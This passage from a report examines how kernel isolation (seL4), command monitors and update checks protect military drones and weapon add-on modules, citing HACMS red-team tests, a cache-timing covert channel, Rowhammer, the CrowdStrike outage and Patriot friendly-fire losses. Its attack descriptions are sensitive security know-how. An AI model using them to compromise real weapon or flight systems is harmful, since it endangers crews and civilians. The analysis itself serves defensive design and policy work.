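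Even a narrow channel can help an intruder if one program has to wait for another. A program often calls a second program and pauses until it answers. Rockwell Collins, which led the team, notes that a compromised program could freeze its caller by never answering. The team put a small intermediary between the two programs to hold their messages, so that neither waits for the other. On the gun mount, fire control avoids the problem by reading the latest aim point from memory.

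In the third step, the engineers replaced the virtual machine for the ground link and mission management with small programs that ran directly on seL4. This removed a copy of Linux from the critical part of the system, though the camera and Wi-Fi software stayed on Linux. The engineers wrote the new programs in Ivory, a language designed to rule out many memory errors. Ivory prevents a program from writing a 33rd entry into a table with room for 32, for example, but it doesn't guarantee that the program behaves correctly.

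In the fourth and final step, the engineers checked the whole system by working out what an intruder could do from each part. The network program was ordinary C code, so an intruder might take it over and insert or alter messages. But a separate program checked that each command came from an authorised ground station and would reject forgeries. An intruder could still block the link, but the team's requirements specified how the aircraft would behave if the link was lost. The camera's virtual machine was the weakest part, and the engineers expected it to have flaws. The worst an intruder could do from there was send false data to the mission manager, so the mission manager had to check the data it received from the virtual machine.

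The flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The flight computer's security therefore depended on the barriers inside the mission computer.

This work required the researchers to replace about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, by DARPA's count. The helicopter's mission computer also needed a new processor, since the old one lacked the hardware support that seL4 requires for virtual machines. Armed forces that want to add isolation to older vehicles may need to make similar changes.

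### The attacks on the rebuilt helicopter

The testers had the design documents, source code and finished programs, so the helicopter's security could not depend on keeping its design secret. DARPA says they spent six weeks trying to break in and failed. The programme then gave them access to the camera's partition, as if they had broken into it, and they could not get out of that partition.

In February 2017 the team repeated the test in flight, with two pilots on board. The testers had administrator rights in the camera's virtual machine, according to Klein and colleagues. They compromised some parts of the system but could not affect the helicopter's safe flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

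Rockwell Collins describes the flight demonstration in more detail. The testers prepared both attacks in advance. For the first, they built a device that plugged into the data recorder's USB socket and emulated a keyboard. It repeatedly sent a command to stow the camera, which would ruin a surveillance mission. The attack worked on the original software. On the rebuilt helicopter, seL4 confined the malicious program to the data recorder's partition, where it could not reach the camera.

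For the second attack, Boeing altered the camera software to imitate a supplier's product that someone had tampered with. In one of its flight modes, the helicopter circles whatever point the camera is pointed at. The altered software reported a false point on a mountain just outside the permitted area. A geofence program compared the helicopter's position and speed with the boundary and was designed to make the helicopter hold its position before it crossed. Cofer and colleagues report that the rebuilt helicopter withstood both attacks.

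Isolation stopped only the USB attack. The false coordinates came through a channel that the camera software was allowed to use, so the helicopter also needed the geofence. The geofence limited the harm but did not detect that the coordinates were false, so false coordinates inside the boundary could still have sent the helicopter to the wrong place.

The six weeks of ground testing provide stronger evidence about unknown weaknesses than the flight does, because the testers could look for their own ways to break in. The flight mainly showed that the rebuilt software still flew the helicopter properly while part of it was under attack.

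### What happened to the quadcopter's camera

In April 2017 the team publicly compared two versions of the quadcopter's software. The attackers entered the camera's virtual machine over Wi-Fi in both versions. One version had a flaw that let them read and change memory outside the virtual machine. They used it to replace the encryption keys, lock out the real operator and land the quadcopter in an area called "hostile territory" for the demonstration.

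In the secure version, the attackers found only blank memory where the keys had been. They then started a program that kept copying itself until Linux crashed, which also stopped the camera software. The operator could still fly the quadcopter and restarted the virtual machine by radio within seconds. Although the attackers failed to take over the aircraft, they disabled its camera for a while, which may be all an enemy wants on a surveillance flight.

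The testers' final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, called the aircraft resilient against most attacks "to a degree rarely seen even in hardened, fielded systems". The testers found no break in the isolation of the verified components. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reported that hackers at DEF CON, a security conference, couldn't break into the quadcopter either, and called its software "unhackable". That word overstates the result, because a failed attack shows only that those attackers did not find a way in with the time and tools they had. Most of the detailed accounts also come from DARPA or the teams it paid, although the testers' job was to find fault.

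### Mission autonomy on seL4

Collins Aerospace, which absorbed Rockwell Collins, has since begun similar work on software much closer to a modern add-on module. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reported the first results under PROVERS, a later DARPA programme. The software, RapidEdge, lets several drones plan and carry out a mission together. An operator sets the goal, and RapidEdge sends commands, such as an airspeed or bank angle, to each drone's autopilot.

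The engineers ran an unmodified copy of RapidEdge in a virtual machine on seL4. That copy ran on a real circuit board, while other computers simulated the aircraft, their sensors and two more RapidEdge applications. The simulated drones completed a surveillance mission and behaved as they had in an earlier flight demonstration.

As in the first step on the Little Bird, the software that flies the aircraft has its own hardware, and seL4 controls what goes in and out of the virtual machine. But seL4 has to let RapidEdge's commands through to the autopilot, and an intruder in one part of RapidEdge could still reach the other parts in the same virtual machine. The presentation shows that mission autonomy can run on seL4, but it doesn't show how well seL4 would contain a hostile version, because it reports no attacks on the system.

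Another problem was that seL4's support for multiple processor cores was unfinished. RapidEdge needs more than one core to run fast enough, so two of the applications ran elsewhere. The team planned to add multicore support later, along with a firewall, a program to monitor behaviour and a separate sandbox for new functions. An armed force could use the sandbox to try a new module without giving it the access that the established software has.

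### Harmful commands from an authorised sender

The HACMS team assumed that an authorised user may give an aircraft any order, including one that destroys it, because designers should not decide in advance what a military operator may need to do. An attacker who steals an operator's identity can therefore also give any order, and Cofer and colleagues saw no straightforward remedy. They also left out radio jamming and attempts to flood the receiver with messages, because nobody can stop an enemy from transmitting.

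*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to protect a drone from a stolen or hostile ground station. The attacker controls the station and has also broken into some of the drone's software, such as its network drivers. seL4 alone would not stop this attacker, because the harmful commands would come from an authorised sender. A program that checks commands would not be enough either, because an attacker who controlled the drone's operating system could send messages around it. The design therefore combines seL4 with a command checker.

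The researchers put the network software in one virtual machine and the flight-control software in another, with shared memory between them. A monitor called DATUM checks each command before the flight-control software receives it. They wrote rules against three attacks on MAVLink, a widely used language of more than 300 commands for controlling drones.

| Attack | Why the drone accepts it | DATUM's rule |
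|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit on how fast the drone may pitch | The new value is within the permitted range but is dangerous in combination with other settings | Check the value against the related settings |
| Open the parachute while the drone is climbing | The manual forbids this, but the software doesn't enforce it | Check the drone's state first |
| Send more waypoints than announced | The drone may store the extra ones and follow them on a later mission | Accept exactly the announced number |

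The pitch attack shows why range checks are not enough. On PX4, a common flight-control program, the pitch-rate limit is normally 220 degrees a second, and an operator may raise it to 1,800. Earlier researchers found that when two other settings were high, a pitch rate of 221 degrees a second crashed the drone. Each setting was permitted on its own, as was each of the XQ-58A commands that could combine into a dive.

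Writing a rule for such combinations is hard. Amorim and colleagues suggest a formula of this kind:

pitch-rate limit ≤ (m₁ × pitch gain) × (m₂ × pitch-rate gain) × (m₃ × feedforward)

The three gains and feedforward settings control how strongly the drone responds, and engineers choose the weights m₁, m₂ and m₃. PX4 sets feedforward to zero by default, which makes the whole right-hand side zero, so the rule would reject every useful limit. With positive weights, the formula also permits faster pitching as the settings rise, although high settings made fast pitching dangerous. The formula is only an illustration, but a real monitor with a mistake like this could ground a drone or let the attack through.

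### Tests of the command monitor

The researchers tested PX4 and another popular flight-control program, ArduPilot, on simulated drones. Each of their three configurations processed between 5,000 and 10,000 messages on a mission with 25 waypoints. They measured memory use and the average delay before a message arrived.

| Configuration | ArduPilot memory | ArduPilot delay | PX4 memory | PX4 delay |
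|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux only | 39 MB | 3.4 ms | 90 MB | 1.0 ms |
| With seL4 isolation | 71 MB | 3.8 ms | 121 MB | 6.7 ms |
| With isolation and DATUM | 85 MB | 4.1 ms | 135 MB | 6.9 ms |

DATUM added only about a quarter of a millisecond of delay. Isolating PX4 added nearly 6 milliseconds, which the researchers attribute mainly to the way their two virtual machines exchange data. They say the ground station could still control the drone reliably. On the gun mount, an extra 6 milliseconds would be small compared with the 100 milliseconds that an aim point already takes to reach the loop.

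DATUM detected all three attacks. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the researchers had written its rules to catch those attacks. They did not report how it handled unfamiliar attacks or how often it rejected legitimate commands. They also sent the attack messages directly to DATUM, so this part of the test did not show whether an intruder in the network software could bypass it. seL4's proofs support the claim that the intruder could not, provided the engineers configured the partitions correctly.

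A monitor also takes some choices away from the operator. Amorim and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled pilot might open the parachute against the rules to slow a drone that is about to hit something, and they leave it to engineers to adjust the rules. On a weapon, someone would have to decide which rules a crew may override, and an attacker with the crew's identity could use the same override.

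### Leaks through timing

An intruder may want to steal information instead of taking control. Suppose an intruder controls both the gun mount's mission planner, which holds a secret route but has no radio, and a maintenance program, which has a radio but no access to the route. The kernel gives the two programs no channel to each other, but they run on the same core, and the maintenance program's time window comes just after the planner's.

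The planner fills the cache with its own data to send a 1 and leaves the cache alone to send a 0. The maintenance program then times a few reads of its own data, and slow reads mean that the planner has displaced that data from the cache. At one bit per 20-millisecond cycle, the planner can send 50 bits a second. That is enough to leak one waypoint each second, to within about a metre, if nothing else disturbs the cache.

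Neither program has exceeded its permissions. Problems like this are the reason for another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, least common mechanism, which is to share as little as possible between programs because anything shared may carry information. seL4's proofs don't cover such leaks, so designers have to block them by other means. Emptying the cache between windows would block this one, but fire control would then start each cycle more slowly. Putting the planner on its own computer would also block it.

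### Flaws in the hardware

Rockwell Collins also excludes attacks on the hardware from seL4's guarantees. One example is Rowhammer, which exploits a weakness in some memory chips. If a program reads the same rows of memory often enough, the electrical disturbance can change bits in neighbouring rows. The MMU allows these reads because they are in the program's own pages, but the changed bits may belong to fire control or to a page table. Another example is a cold boot attack, in which someone with physical access to a computer restarts it and reads the data still in memory, which may include encryption keys.

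Error-correcting memory makes Rowhammer attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. Running the recogniser on a separate computer with its own memory chips prevents it from disturbing fire control's memory this way. That protection may be worth the extra weight and power if designers expect a capable enemy to target a module.

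## Installing and updating modules in the field

An intruder who can't break into a running recogniser may be able to hide hostile code in its next update. An honest supplier's mistake can do as much damage, because it may reach every vehicle on the same day. The host therefore has to check each update before using it, and be able to restore an earlier version if the checks miss something.

### Following one update to the gun mount

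Suppose an enemy starts using new decoys, and version 7 of the gun mount's recogniser keeps reporting them as tanks. The supplier retrains the recogniser and sends out version 8. Armed forces publish little about how they update weapons, so the steps below follow common practice on other computers.

| Step | What happens | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Build record | The supplier lists everything that went into version 8 | A library with a known flaw |
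| Signature | The host checks who signed the package | Forgery, or tampering after signing |
| Permission list | The host compares what version 8 requests with what the army has approved | A new request for network access |
| Compatibility check | The host compares message formats and resource needs | Bearings in the wrong unit |
| Spare slot | The host stores version 8 beside version 7 | A power cut during installation |
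| Trial run | Version 8 processes live frames, but fire control ignores its output | Crashes, late answers and absurd aim points |
| Activation | The crew switches versions while the gun is safe | A change of software during an engagement |
| Automatic return | The host restarts version 7 if version 8 keeps crashing | Crashes that appear only in use |

A build record, or software bill of materials, lists the libraries and tools behind a package. If someone later finds a flaw in an image library, the army can look up which vehicles use that library. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 extend this idea to AI that helps write software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used, and a person must approve any AI-written change to a safety-critical function.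 A recogniser's own training data needs a similar record, because most of its behaviour comes from that data.

The compatibility check matters because the host's other checks can miss a mismatch. Version 7 sends bearings in hundredths of a degree. If version 8 sends thousandths, a vehicle at 12.4 degrees is sent as 12,400, which the host reads as 124 degrees and rejects. But a vehicle at 2 degrees is sent as 2,000, which the host reads as 20 degrees and accepts because it is inside the permitted arc. The barrel then points 18 degrees away from the vehicle. A version number for the message format prevents this, as long as the supplier remembers to change it when the format changes.

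During the trial run, only the monitoring partition reads version 8's aim points. Version 7 uses the recogniser's whole share of the processor, so the two versions take turns, and each can make only five suggestions a second. The crew would therefore hold the trial between missions. The monitor can count crashes and late answers, but a person has to judge the disagreements, since version 8 is supposed to disagree with version 7 about the decoys. If the camera sits on the barrel, the trial also can't show what happens once version 8 controls the aim, when each movement of the barrel changes the next frame and small errors may build into a swing.

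After activation, the host treats version 8 as unconfirmed for a while. If version 8 crashes three times in ten minutes, the host goes back to version 7 instead of leaving the crew without a recogniser. This works only if version 8 has not overwritten any settings that version 7 needs.

### What a signature proves

To sign version 8, the supplier's computer calculates a hash, a short number that depends on every byte of the package, and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The gun mount's host holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The host recalculates the hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. The check fails if even one byte of the package has changed since it was signed.

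A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the supplier's key signed exactly these bytes, but the code may still contain the supplier's bugs. If an intruder changes the code before the supplier signs it, or steals the key, the host will accept the result as genuine. The army could add its own signature after testing the package and configure the host to require both. The second signature would show that the army had approved version 8, but the reliability of that approval would depend on how good the tests were.

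An intruder could also reinstall an old version, such as version 5, which has a valid signature but a well-known flaw. Hosts can prevent this by storing the lowest version number they will accept, but that minimum must still allow automatic return to the previous version. The gun mount's host could accept version 7 until version 8 is confirmed, and then raise the minimum to 8. If version 8 failed after that, the host would have only its simpler fallback.

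Some of these checks are in the Sensor Open Systems Architecture (SOSA), an industry standard for military sensor systems. Edwards (2022), who works for the military computer supplier Curtiss-Wright, explains in *Sensor Open Systems Architecture (SOSA), unmanned vehicles, and trusted computing* that the standard covers verifying packages, confirming that a module belongs on the system and granting access to privileged functions. At start-up, security software classes the system as protected, degraded or compromised. Designers choose the response, which can include blocking certain modules or shutting the system down. A defensive gun probably should not shut down just because its mission planner has a doubtful signature.

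### The CrowdStrike failure, July 2024

A genuine update from a trusted supplier caused one of the largest computer failures on record. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike made more than 8 million Windows computers restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, detects and blocks attacks. Part of it runs inside the Windows kernel as a driver, where it can monitor every program that starts and every file that changes. CrowdStrike updates the driver's code in full releases but sends out new detection rules separately, as data files. CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

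CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February, the company had introduced a type of rule with 21 inputs, but the driver supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because every rule of that type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the driver never looked it up. When one of the new rules in July required a particular value, the driver tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20 and caused a page fault. Because the fault happened inside the kernel, it stopped the whole computer.

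The mistake closely resembles the recogniser writing a 33rd entry to a table with room for 32, except that the driver read past the end instead of writing past it. A page fault like this in the recogniser's own partition would have stopped only the recogniser. Restarting the Windows computers did not help, probably because the driver loads early in start-up to catch malware that also loads early.

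Several checks could have caught the miscount.

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Development tests | All 12 automated test cases accepted any value for the 21st input |
| Stress test | The test rule also matched any value |
| CrowdStrike's validator for rule files | It assumed that the driver supplied 21 inputs |
| Earlier releases to customers | None of those rules used the 21st input |
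| Windows certification | It tested the driver with the rule files of the time, not with later ones |
| Staged release | CrowdStrike did not release these files in stages |

The compatibility check was the most direct chance to catch the error, but the validator compared the rules with a description of the driver instead of the driver itself. CrowdStrike has since made the driver check the length of the list before reading it, and now tests every new rule. It also releases rule files to small groups first and gives customers more control over when to install them. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows installations were online again.

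As CrowdStrike's analysis stresses, the file was configuration data and not code, but it determined what highly privileged code did next. A recogniser's trained model and its list of target types are also data that determine what code does, so the host should put a new model through the same steps as new code.

Moving security products out of the kernel would also limit the damage from such mistakes, because a product that crashes outside the kernel should normally leave Windows running. CrowdStrike wrote in August 2024 that Windows did not yet have enough support for a robust product with no kernel driver. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would give selected security companies a private preview of a platform for running their products outside the kernel.

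Staged release limits the damage only if the first group is large enough for the fault to appear. Suppose an army has 400 gun mounts and gives version 8 to four of them for a week. A fault like CrowdStrike's would disable four mounts instead of 400. But a fault that crashes each mount about once in 200 days has only a 13% chance of appearing in that week. With 40 mounts in the first group, the chance rises to about 75%. Until the other mounts are updated, the new decoys keep fooling their recognisers.

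### The US Army's command prototype

Checking individual updates is of limited use if the platform they run on does not control what people and programs can access. The US Army encountered this problem in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. NGC2 is not a weapon control system, but it hosts applications from many suppliers. Anduril and its partners had an 11-month, $99.6 million agreement to build the prototype, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*.

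On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, signed a memo that identified "critical deficiencies" in the prototype's basic security controls. Breaking Defense obtained the memo, and Pomerleau reported on it in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. The memo included the line "we cannot control who sees what", according to a Reuters report carried by The Sunday Guardian. The Defense Post reported that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance. An intruder with one stolen account could presumably have done the same.

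The memo also criticised the platform's third-party applications. According to Evotek's *US Army Memo*, a secondhand summary, some had not been through the Army's security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others had more than 200 vulnerabilities each. These counts don't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used. BNN Bloomberg (2025) quotes the memo's conclusion that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an enemy might gain lasting, undetected access.

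Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir, one of its partners, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. That could be true without contradicting the memo, because a system can give every user too much access even if one of its components is sound.

The Army told Breaking Defense that it had mitigated several of the risks. Its chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said that most of the problems took days or weeks to fix and that one application still needed work, according to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, an automated news summary. The Army was judging its own programme and gave outsiders little they could check.

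The Army has since expanded NGC2. In June 2026 it chose Anduril, working with Palantir, to lead the system's shared data layer, which Breaking Defense (2026) called the first major contract beyond the prototype. Soldiers used NGC2 in a large experiment in California in July, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. The contract and the experiment suggest the Army is satisfied with the system, but neither is evidence that a particular flaw is gone.

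### What to test again after a change

Retraining can change a recogniser in unintended ways. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, machine-learning systems often react chaotically to small changes in input, which makes them very hard to test comprehensively. A Department of Defense guidebook (2025) recommends that testers join a project early and keep evaluating the model as developers refine it.

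The module itself needs testing on old images as well as new ones. Suppose version 7 found the vehicle in 1,800 of 2,000 stored images and version 8 finds it in 1,840. The score has risen from 90% to 92%, but version 8 may have found the vehicle in 100 images where version 7 missed it and missed it in 60 where version 7 found it. If most of those 60 show vehicles in snow, the update has made the recogniser worse for units in the far north.

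Engineers also have to retest the interface by sending the host correct, malformed and extreme messages in version 8's format. They should run these tests on the real host, because CrowdStrike's validator relied on a description of the software and passed an update that crashed Windows computers.

A more accurate module can still make the

 weapon perform worse if it runs too slowly. Suppose version 8 is more accurate but needs 70 milliseconds of processor time per frame instead of 50. It gets 10 milliseconds in each cycle, so it produces an aim point every 140 milliseconds. Each aim point is 140 milliseconds old when fire control first uses it and would be 260 milliseconds old on the last pass before the next one arrives. The host rejects anything older than 200 milliseconds, so fire control would have no valid aim point for three of every seven passes. Fire control would still meet all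 its deadlines, but the barrel would keep stopping and starting.

The crew's reactions are part of the combined behaviour. The operator's consent lapses each time the recogniser switches between two neighbouring vehicles, so if version 8 switches more often than version 7 did, the operator has to renew consent more often. After the tenth request in a minute, the operator may start to consent without looking, which tests of the recogniser alone would not reveal.

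With robust partitioning, engineers don't have to retest fire control itself when they update a module, provided that the new version has the same permissions, processor window and memory bandwidth as the old one.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on weapons that use autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, or by about the start of September. In July, Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued that the definitions needed updating because people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, so the rules described here are those of 2023.

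After a weapon's initial operational tests, any change must undergo "appropriate" testing to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers use automated tools where they can and look for new operating states, meaning conditions the system can be in. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can require extra tests for each new state. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, the director may require new operational tests of the whole system. A version 8 that only recognises more decoys would probably add no states, but one that introduced an automatic search mode would add a new state.

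Some changes also need approval from senior officials. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if officials judge that its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures have changed too much for the earlier approval to cover it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

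The gun mount is semi-autonomous under this definition because the operator selects each target, so it doesn't need the senior review. It would probably need one if an update let the gun choose targets and fire without consent, with exceptions such as supervised defence of a crewed vehicle against incoming missiles. Isolation also helps with compliance, because the host and the firing circuit enforce the operator's consent, so a new recogniser cannot turn the gun into an autonomous weapon by itself.

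The directive also requires officials to verify, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A force that could not update its recognisers promptly would fail this requirement, however careful its testing was.

### Legal reviews of updates

Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to check whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined but conducts similar reviews. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when a service buys an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon and when it intends to modify one. It does not specify how large a software change must be to count as a modification.

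The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) explains that legal reviews of weapons traditionally concerned hardware and software that changed little after fielding. For example, a lawyer who approved version 7 of a weapon's software relied on evidence about what that version would treat as a tank. Version 8 may treat different objects as tanks, so that evidence no longer fully describes the weapon. Frequent updates also make it harder to keep the records current, and suppliers may refuse to reveal how their algorithms work.

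According to the same article, modular designs can help because a standard interface makes it easier to record what each supplier's software does in simulation and in flight. Run-time monitors also help by keeping the software within limits that testers have already examined. For the gun mount, a lawyer could rely on the same turning limits and consent rules for every version of the recogniser. But those limits and rules don't determine whether the recogniser can tell an ambulance from a troop carrier, so the lawyer would still need new test results for each version.

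### Does isolation justify faster approval?

Much of the argument for faster approval concerns the harm caused by delay. An opinion article published by AFCEA, a military communications association, calls for the Pentagon to drop the testing requirement in Directive 3000.09, arguing that testing after every software change cancels out the advantages of machine learning and leaves the United States behind China. The article is not about isolation, and it overstates the burden of the directive's 2023 text, which calls for appropriate testing but does not require a full retest after every change.

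The Pentagon has already moved towards faster approval for weapons that defend against drones. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to the Pentagon's announcement, carried in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. Vincent (2026) reported in November that Hegseth had issued a corrected version, in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

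Under the memo's wording, isolation could make a difference. If version 8 has the same permissions, message format and resource limits as version 7, its supplier can argue that the change creates no new risk to the host. The same reasoning justifies running software of different criticality on one computer, and it is strong when the risk is crashes, overruns or stray writes.

The case for a fast update route is much weaker when a module affects the weapon's choice of targets. The army wants version 8 because it will send different aim points, and the host will act on them. A new model that mistakes buses for tanks is a material change even if it never exceeds its permissions. CrowdStrike's failure is a warning because the company treated its rule files as low-risk updates and released them with fewer precautions than its code. A fast route for "isolated" modules could encourage the same habit,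 particularly if engineers gradually gave the modules more permissions but kept using that route.

A sensible compromise would be to shorten the review of the host when the permissions and interface stay the same, but keep the tests of recognition and of the crew's response. Isolation would then save less time than its supporters might hope. At ten frames a second, version 8 can process 2,000 stored images in under four minutes. Photographing the new decoys in different weather and having people check the answers takes far longer, and isolation doesn't speed up that work.

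## Failures that isolation does not stop

None of the barriers described so far can detect whether an answer is correct. A recogniser can stay inside its partition, finish on time and send a correctly formed message, yet still mistake one vehicle for another.

### A friendly vehicle that passes every check

Suppose a later version of the gun mount's recogniser adds two numbers to each message, a code for the type of vehicle and a confidence score out of 100. The designers add a seventh check, which rejects any score below 90. A friendly troop carrier returns from patrol, driving towards the gun from the enemy's side with mud over its markings. The recogniser labels it an enemy carrier with a score of 97.

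| Check | What the host finds |
|---|---|
| Sender | The message came through the recogniser's channel |
| Format | Six whole numbers of the right length |
| Range | The bearing, 8.2 degrees, is inside the permitted arc |
| Age | The camera took the frame 100 ms ago |
| Rate | This is the tenth message in the last second |
| Permission | The mount is in tracking mode |
| Confidence | The score is above 90 |

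The message passes, the barrel turns to 8.2 degrees, and the host draws its marker on the troop carrier. Only the operator can now prevent the shot, and the operator sees a muddy vehicle coming from the enemy's direction.

The confidence score is a limited check on the label because the same calculation produces both. The mud that causes a wrong label can also cause a high score. Even if labels with a score of 97 were right 97% of the time, 30 in every 1,000 would be wrong. The 97% would also depend on the mix of vehicles in the engineers' tests. Where friendly vehicles greatly outnumber enemy ones, a larger share of the "enemy" labels will be on friendly vehicles.

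### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot, the air-defence system that failed at Dhahran in 1991, shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq after its software misclassified them. That software was part of Patriot's core, not an add-on module, but the cases show that working software can still mislead a crew into firing on its own side.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, so the Patriot crew fired in self-defence and killed both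 airmen.

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which also classified the aircraft as a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that a second battery then made the same mistake. The matching reports made all three crews more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

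*Classification errors* played a part in both losses. The British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and argued for narrower criteria based on the missiles Iraq had. Hawley (2007) wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, that Patriot had misclassified objects in a series of earlier tests. Developers had not fully fixed the problem in later software, and the crews' training did not cover it.

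Friendly traffic was so heavy that even rare errors were dangerous. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine ballistic missiles engaged by Patriots. US Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or one per 20,500 flights. But they fired at only 11 targets in the war, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. A classifier can therefore be right about almost every aircraft it tracks and still be wrong in a large share of engagements.

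*Missing information* also contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The aircraft's IFF equipment had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The Patriot battery could send encrypted IFF queries but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. According to the inquiry, a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

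*Reliance on automation* left little chance of catching the error. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry said the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. It put the decision time at about a minute, while Hawley puts it at under ten seconds. The crew could have called the neighbouring battery in a minute, but in ten seconds it could have done little except accept or reject the computer's classification.

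The two governments explained the Tornado's loss differently. US Central Command blamed the failed IFF equipment for the misidentification and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, including the IFF failure. The British account is more useful to designers because equipment fails in every war, and the failure of one transponder should not be enough to cause a shootdown.

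Air defences still shoot down friendly aircraft by mistake. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected. Central Command was still investigating the cause when Janes reported the losses, so the incident is not evidence about AI or add-on software.

### Would isolation have saved the aircraft?

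If Patriot's classification software had run in its own partition on a proven kernel, the same broad criteria would have produced the same labels, and the crews would have seen the same symbols. Isolation also would not have repaired the Tornado's IFF equipment or delivered the missing codes.

Isolation might have made Patriot's software easier to change, because engineers could have narrowed the criteria for Iraq without retesting the missile guidance. But the developers had already upgraded the software without fully fixing its known errors, so slow testing does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

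Isolation could even have done harm if its designers had restricted information too strictly. The battery that shot down the Tornado needed more data from outside, and a module with the fewest possible permissions may lack the input that would correct its mistake.

A *plausibility check*, which compares an answer with information from another source, would have had a better chance of preventing the Tornado's loss. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which are routes on which air defences expect friendly aircraft. However, an enemy who discovers a corridor can fly down it too.

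On the gun mount, the host could compare each aim point with position reports that friendly vehicles send by radio, and reject any aim point that might be on one of them. The older the reports, the more aim points the host has to reject. A vehicle driving at 15 metres a second may be up to 30 metres from a position it reported two seconds ago. If that position was 500 metres straight ahead, the host has to reject aim points within about 3.4 degrees of it. If reports arrive only every 30 seconds, the vehicle may move 450 metres between reports, and the host would have to reject the gun's whole arc.

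A missing report should not count as evidence that a vehicle is hostile. Patriot treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of an enemy missile, so a fault on the Tornado made the aircraft more likely to be classified as one.

### Sensors that mislead the module and the monitor

A plausibility check is of little use if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the module. Several sensors do not always solve the problem, as the crash of an F-35A fighter in Alaska on 28 January 2025 showed. According to the 354th Fighter Wing's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash*, water in the hydraulic fluid froze and kept the nose landing gear from retracting properly. While the pilot tried to straighten the nose gear, ice also formed in the main landing gear and kept it from extending fully.

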